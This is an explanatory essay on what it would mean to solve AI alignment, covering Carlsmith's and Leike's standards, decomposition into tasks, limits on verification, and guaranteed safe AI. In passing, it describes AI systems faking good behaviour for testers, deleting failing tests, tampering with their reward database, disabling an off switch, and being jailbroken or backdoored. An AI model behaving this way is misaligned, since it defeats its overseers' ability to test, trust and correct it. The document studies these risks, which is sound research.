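The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the alignment problem solved if people have built superintelligent agents, can safely use those agents' main beneficial abilities, and have avoided a loss of control. Superintelligent agents are AI systems that are vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. A loss of control means that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. In Carlsmith's terms, people have avoided the problem if they never build such agents, and have handled it if they build them but can safely use them only for something like mathematics in a sealed environment.

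Carlsmith sets aside several other standards that people sometimes have in mind.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can safely go on to build the most powerful agents that are possible |
| Fully competitive safety | They can do so as fast as developers who take no precautions |
| Permanent safety | Nobody ever loses control later |
| Near-term safety | Nobody loses control in roughly the first few decades |
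| Complete alignment | The AI shares the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection |

He reasons that people who had solved the problem in his sense could get safe, superintelligent help with the rest. He accepts the awkward consequence that one developer could have solved the problem while another developer's system is about to take over.

A system that people could trust with any amount of power would have to be completely aligned. Yudkowsky calls such a system a sovereign, because it would be safe even if it accepted no correction from anyone. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith grants that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would leave a world of almost no value. He concludes that people should aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, whatever else it wants. Such a system can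 have odd motives and still be safe, much as an image classifier can be reliable in use even though it misclassifies some doctored pictures that would not fool a person.

He admits that a system that also has some long-term goal may look for a harmful route that none of its refusals cover. He also thinks that relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, even if it might work.

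Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described something closer to the strict standard in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022). He wrote that alignment research could either stay ahead of AI's abilities indefinitely or find a permanent solution. A permanent solution would have four parts: a formal theory of what alignment means, a fair process for finding out what people value, training that produces fully aligned systems, and tools to prove that a given system is fully aligned. Leike did not know whether either path was possible. His own work had a less ambitious goal, a system aligned well enough to help with alignment research.

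### Six tasks

Carlsmith has also described how developers might give a system safe motives. In a talk in September 2025, he divided the work into four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions wherever developers can test it safely.
2. Make sure that it is not faking good behaviour to mislead them.
3. Learn enough about generalisation to be justifiably confident that it will also follow instructions where a failure would be catastrophic.
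4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

He expects faking to be the hardest part and the instructions to be comparatively easy, since sabotage and takeover violate almost any reasonable instruction.

Leike's parts concern what a proof would need, and Carlsmith's steps concern the motives of one system. A solution for the whole chain from wants to outcomes would have to do six things:

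- state the target in a form that someone can check;
- predict behaviour beyond the training data, with a known error;
- find training that yields a wanted behaviour;
- verify the particular system that people will use;
- keep the result as the system's abilities and surroundings change;
- notice mistakes and correct them.

The argument for each is that an overseer could manage the other five and still fail.

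Even if the grid company can predict exactly which customers its agent will cut off in any heatwave, it cannot tell whether those are the right customers unless it has settled the order of disconnection. For this one decision, a list that an auditor can compare with the logs is a checkable target, and no formula is needed. For humanity's values as a whole, Leike wants a process that includes every group, stays independent of any company or country, adapts as values change, and is simple enough for most people to understand. He says it might be impossible in theory to satisfy all of these fully, but a process could still work in practice.

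Developers have to predict how a system will behave in the worst cases because they can't test it there. They test it where its failures are survivable, then depend on it where they are not, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes." This can work. He is confident that his friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. But the people judging the tests may be unable to tell whether a superhuman system behaved well. Some situations are impossible to stage, such as a world in which someone has cracked a widely used form of encryption. The system may also be trying to mislead its testers, a problem the moon landing's engineers didn't face. The margin of error matters as much as the prediction, because a forecast that the agent will black out the region in 0.1% of heatwaves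 is of little use if the true figure could be 10%.

A company that could only predict an agent's behaviour would have to keep training agents and rejecting them until one happened to be good. Developers already know of many failures that they can't train away, such as models' vulnerability to prompts that get round their safeguards. Patterning has steered small networks towards one or the other of two known rules, but nobody has a general method for choosing the training that yields a given behaviour.

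A complete solution would have to verify the particular system, because good training does not always give the same result. The bracket networks, for example, learned different rules from identical data. Someone may also have tampered with the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. Any check applies only to the file of numbers the checkers examined, so if the company later compresses the network to fit its hardware, it is running a system that nobody has verified.

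Even a verified system can become unsafe without any change inside it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (95% confidence would require about three million miles without a failure.) The inference breaks down if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Heavier use also raises the chance of at least one failure. An agent that fails on average once in a million actions has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first million. To handle changes in ability, Carlsmith recommends making a system more capable while it is still contained, testing it again, and only then giving it more options.

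A complete solution must include correction because people will make mistakes in the other five tasks. The engineers whose agent loosened the safety thresholds saw fewer outages and had no reason to intervene, so people need evidence other than the score to notice a mistake. The system must also let people correct it. But correction cannot replace prediction, because people cannot retrain a system that has already disempowered them.

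### What a weaker standard can drop

The strict standard and Carlsmith's require different things of each task.

| Task | A system trusted with any amount of power | A system that follows instructions safely |
|---|---|---|
| State the target | Everything people would value after reflection | Instructions as they arise, and a list of forbidden conduct |
| Predict behaviour | In any future the system might create | In the dangerous situations it will actually meet |
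| Find the training | For exactly the right values | For reliable obedience and refusal, whatever the motives behind them |
| Verify the system | Once, before release | For each version and each kind of use |
| Keep the result | For ever | Until the next version, which the current one can help to check |
| Notice and correct | Impossible after release, so everything else has to be right | Indispensable |

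The weaker standard drops most of the first task, because people can tell an agent to leave the safety thresholds alone without settling what a good future looks like. It also relaxes the demand for permanence. But it depends much more on correction, which the strict standard does without. A company that chooses the weaker standard because it is easier, and then lets the agent run unwatched for months, gets the benefits of neither standard because nobody is there to correct the agent.

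In an earlier set of notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith suggests relying on an honest question-answerer. People would ask it what a proposed action would do, then use the answer to decide whether to allow the action. This makes the target simpler still, but the question-answerer is the direct translator that the vault's owner was trying to train. The hard part becomes getting true answers in words people understand, rather than describing what they want.

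A company doesn't need a theory of a narrow tool's motives if the tool can only choose from a short list of approved actions and every combination of those actions is harmless.

### Whether the work divides

Six tasks would be easier to manage if different people could finish them separately. The best-known division is the one between outer and inner alignment. Let d measure how far apart two things are in what they favour. If d behaves like an ordinary distance, then

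d(T, π) ≤ d(T, S) + d(S, π)

where T is the target, S the training objective and π the trained policy. One team can make the objective match the target while another makes the system pursue the objective, and if both distances are small, the system must be close to the target. The split also helps people to diagnose failures, as it did with the agent that deleted failing tests.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that both halves are harder than the original problem. Suppose the overseer wants diamonds and trains a system to seek plans that a grader rates highly for producing diamonds. A system that has fully adopted this aim has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, so the grader has to withstand a system that the same developers are making as clever as possible. Turner is 95%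 confident that any such grader can be fooled. He adds that nobody has written a safe objective even for copying one strawberry and then stopping.

Turner argues that the training objective doesn't have to express the goal. The objective is a tool for changing the mechanisms inside a network, just as a chisel is a tool for shaping a statue, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Turner's main example is people, whose values grew out of rewards in the brain, though most people didn't come to want those rewards above all else.

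Turner's point is that keeping both distances in the inequality small is sufficient but not necessary, because S can be far from T and still produce a policy close to T. Anthropic's training on ethical advice to users is a modest example, since it sharply reduced a model's own misconduct. But a developer who doesn't rely on the inequality needs some other reason to expect a good result. To use the objective as a chisel, the developer has to know how each training step will change the model. That requires solving the two tasks about prediction and training, which nobody has done for large models.

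Under this split, a single training step can also count as an improvement when it makes the agent behave worse. Suppose the grid company's agent has a component that estimates how many points each plan will earn. The agent thinks of a new plan to edit the database where its points are stored. At first the component rates this plan low, because it resembles nothing that has earned points before. A training update then makes the estimates more accurate, and the component rates the plan much higher. The agent now tracks its actual reward more closely, so its inner alignment has improved, but it is about to tamper with the database. Someone could call this an outer failure, but penalising tampering in the reward function may not prevent it, because the plan overwrites whatever the function awards, which may include the penalty. Here the company wants an update that moves the agent towards the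 target and away from the objective.

A more sweeping claim is that dividing the problem into parts doesn't work unless the system can already extend human values to situations that people have not considered. Take the seemingly separate problem of building an agent that doesn't resist its off switch. An agent made indifferent to being switched off would never stop anyone from pressing the switch, but in a power shortage it might cut the switch's circuit, because it has no reason to keep the switch working. Engineers want an agent that respects what the switch is for. Such an agent would have to weigh the switch against a hospital's power supply and judge what counts as an adequate substitute while the circuit is down, so building it involves much of the larger problem of extending human values.

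The example shows that specifying one part relies on judgement about others, but not that every part needs all of that judgement. Carlsmith observes that the conduct people most need to prevent is usually flagrant, and that borderline cases of manipulation or disobedience tend to be less harmful because they are borderline. An agent could be poor at weighing a switch against a hospital and still reliably recognise that it must not disable every switch at once. How much of the work can be divided therefore depends on the standard. A team could finish almost nothing on its own if the standard is complete alignment, but a good deal if it is safe instruction-following.

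### Limits on verification

Some limits apply no matter how people divide the work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* collects results on such limits and concludes that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use.

The most absolute of them concern undecidability. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Suppose a verifier could correctly determine whether any given agent would ever disconnect the hospital. For any computer program P, we could build an agent that runs P and, if P ever finishes, disconnects the hospital. The verifier's answer would then reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so no such verifier can exist. Agarwal (2026), whom Großmann cites, shows that alignment properties are also undecidable for any AI architecture that can carry out every possible computation.

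But the company doesn't need a verifier that works for every agent. It can build an agent that always stops after 10,000 steps, which makes the question answerable in principle. It can also use a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the agents that pass. Turing's theorem rules out only a verifier that always gives a definite, correct answer when there are no restrictions on the agent.

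Questions that are answerable in principle may still take too long. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 for a negative one, a rule called ReLU. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2^300 patterns, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that, as far as anyone knows, the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially. A tiny network shows where the work comes from:

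y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 3

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 2. A quick method bounds each unit separately. The first gives between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so y lies between −2 and 3, which is too loose to prove the claim. She then splits the range. When x is below 1, the second unit is off and y = x, which is less than 1. When x is 1 or more, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This completes the proof, but it takes two cases instead of one, and in the worst case each further unit doubles the number of cases.

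The hardness result concerns the worst case, and typical cases may be easier. An engineer can also choose networks that need few splits, or accept the quick method's looser bound if it is good enough. The hardness result doesn't show that these measures will be enough for large language models. In 2022, Leike wrote that the best methods could verify only that tiny changes to a picture would not confuse a small image classifier. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 10^10,000 possible inputs.

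Monitoring a system in use also has limits. Großmann cites a proof by Ball and colleagues (2026) that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof constructs such models, so it does not show how common they are. A filter could block every prompt not classified as safe, but it would then block many legitimate requests.

A solution is also limited by how much people can communicate about what they want. In the worst case, where a million customers hold independent views on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, learning every view takes at least a billion bits. A company that only wants to know what share of customers holds each view needs far less. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate all 1,000 shares within about 7 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But that sample has a 37% chance of entirely missing a group that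 makes up one customer in a thousand, such as people on ventilators at home.

### Aligned parts and aligned wholes

Großmann also argues that verifying each system would not make a society of them safe. Suppose three power companies border a fourth that has 50 megawatts to spare, and each company's agent plans to import 30 megawatts from it in an emergency. Each plan is safe on its own, so an auditor who examined only one agent would approve it. In a heatwave that hits all three regions, the agents together draw 90 megawatts and the fourth grid fails.

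Experiments suggest the same. Großmann describes a study by Shen and colleagues (2026) that compared single agents with organisations of several agents, all built on models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations were more effective at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Bajaj and colleagues (2026) found that changing the order in which agents interact could substantially alter their collective decision, even with the same models and prompts. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. The studies therefore cannot show that perfectly aligned agents formed a misaligned group.

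The power companies could fix their problem by verifying a different property. If each agent provably never imports more than 16 megawatts, the total never exceeds 48, however the agents interact. Safe components don't always make a safe system, but engineers can look for properties that do carry over from the components to the whole. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach of building systems from smaller verified components among its priorities. It works when someone has foreseen the interaction and can divide up the shared resource. Großmann is more worried about interactions that nobody foresaw, for example when AI makes it so easy to file official comments or applications that public offices can't cope. In such cases, the definition of a good agent doesn't imply a cap for each agent, so someone has to watch the institutions as well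 as the systems.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most demanding proposal that researchers are working on tries to do several of the six tasks with mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues call it guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

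They argue that testing alone cannot give high confidence, since testers may miss a failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare the present state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers had a deeper theory, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

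A power line makes a simple example. Let x be how many degrees hotter the line is than the air. In each period the line loses a tenth of this excess heat and gains u degrees from the current, so

x(next) = 0.9x + u

This is the world model. The specification is that x must never pass 60. Suppose that a small gatekeeper program blocks any command from the agent that would make u larger than 5. The proof then has three steps:

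1. The line starts with x at 50 or less.
2. If x is at most 50 in one period, it is at most 0.9 × 50 + 5 = 50 in the next.
3. So x never passes 50, and therefore never passes 60.

These few lines cover every sequence of commands the agent could send, even if it recognises tests or wants to burn the line down, and nobody has to look inside its network. The method also scales better than the example suggests, because the number 50 serves as a certificate, something hard to find in complicated systems but easy to check. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann proposes training neural networks to find such certificates for systems as complex as a grid.

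Now suppose the line has a cracked joint, like line 7, so that the same current heats it by 8 degrees per period. Starting from 50, x rises to 53, 55.7, 58.1 and then 60.3. The proof contains no error and the line has overheated. In general, a safety guarantee of this kind can fail in three places:

P(harm) ≤ P(the world model is wrong) + P(the specification misses the harm) + P(the system violates the specification in the model)

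If the three chances are 2%, 1% and 1%, the total is 4%. A proof that cuts the last chance to one in a billion leaves the total at just over 3%.

Großmann makes a general version of this objection, which is that the guarantee depends on an accurate world model, a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. Dalrymple and colleagues answer by asking for cautious models that cover everything that might plausibly happen. If the company assumed that any joint may be cracked, it could prove the line safe only by holding the worst-case heating to 6 degrees instead of 8, a cut of a quarter on every line, sound or not. A model of the whole economy that allowed for everything plausible might not permit the system to do anything.

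Learned world models could be more precise, but they introduce their own errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods for measuring how far a learned model departs from the environment, and the second task requires knowing that error. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate prediction does not establish safety, because mistakes in observation, planning or feedback can also cause unsafe decisions and can persist when the system updates itself.

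A conditional guarantee still has an advantage over a good test record. Both depend on assumptions, in the test record's case that future use will resemble the tests, but a proof's assumptions are explicit, so people can monitor them. On the cracked line, the model predicts a reading of at most 50 after the first period, but the sensor shows 53. A monitor that compares the two can raise the alarm three periods before the line passes its limit. Ammann's programme includes this kind of run-time monitoring. It lets people correct the system when an assumption behind the verification fails, as long as the failure shows up in something the company measures and leaves time to act.

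The approach suits a power line because physics provides the world model and the specification is a temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues would also like to verify that a system never harms anyone, but they concede that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise, although theoretical proposals exist. One compromise is to guarantee only some parts of a system. The *Singapore Consensus* suggests moving some of what a network has learned into verified code. It compares this to a physicist who could program a rule for steering a rocket, but not how she recognises her mother.

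### When proofs become cheap

For most of this proposal's history, the obvious objection was the effort the proofs would take. In 2022, Leike thought that proving a system aligned would be incredibly difficult, partly because the theorem alone would take up at least 175 gigabytes for a model the size of GPT-3. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs that are millions of lines long. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the system that wrote it.

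The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has already changed its £59 million programme on guaranteed safety because of this kind of progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explained that he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised AI for the work, because he expected general models to acquire many of the abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this into tools for writing and checking mathematical models.

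Dalrymple also expects proof-checking to be a better training signal than tests. An agent can pass a test by handling only the cases in it, or by deleting it, whereas a proof has to cover every case. This removes one kind of reward hacking, but it does not help when the theorem fails to express what people want. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts lists and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this requirement. The company should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, an agent could provably ensure that every overload alarm on the grid is answered within a second by acknowledging each one automatically.

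Ammann writes that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. Mathematicians agreed long ago on the statements of famous conjectures, so AI only has to supply the proofs, but there is no agreed statement of "this system is aligned." Leike considered the formal theory of alignment and the verification tools the two hardest parts, and he was far less certain how hard the theory would be. Making proofs easier to produce has advanced the tools but left the theory roughly where it was.

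They do help people write better specifications. The company can ask an AI system to look for a program that meets the stated requirement but behaves absurdly, and it would find the empty list at once. The company can also ask for a proof that the requirement implies something else it cares about, and study the counterexample if the proof fails. It might find in an afternoon loopholes that would otherwise take a year of use to discover. But the search is limited to what the world model represents, so if the model has no variable for patients on ventilators at home, no counterexample will include them. And someone still has to recognise that each counterexample is bad, which is easy for an empty list and much harder for a plan to run a national grid.

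Ammann's programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. Ammann now considers a timely international agreement less likely, and the programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Through its *Safeguarded AI* funding call, ARIA is seeking critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. Engineers can write such assumptions for a firewall. The programme is also funding research for decisions such as the order in which a grid disconnects its customers. This research covers how the people affected could deliberate over acceptable risks, and how to combine their answers when they disagree.
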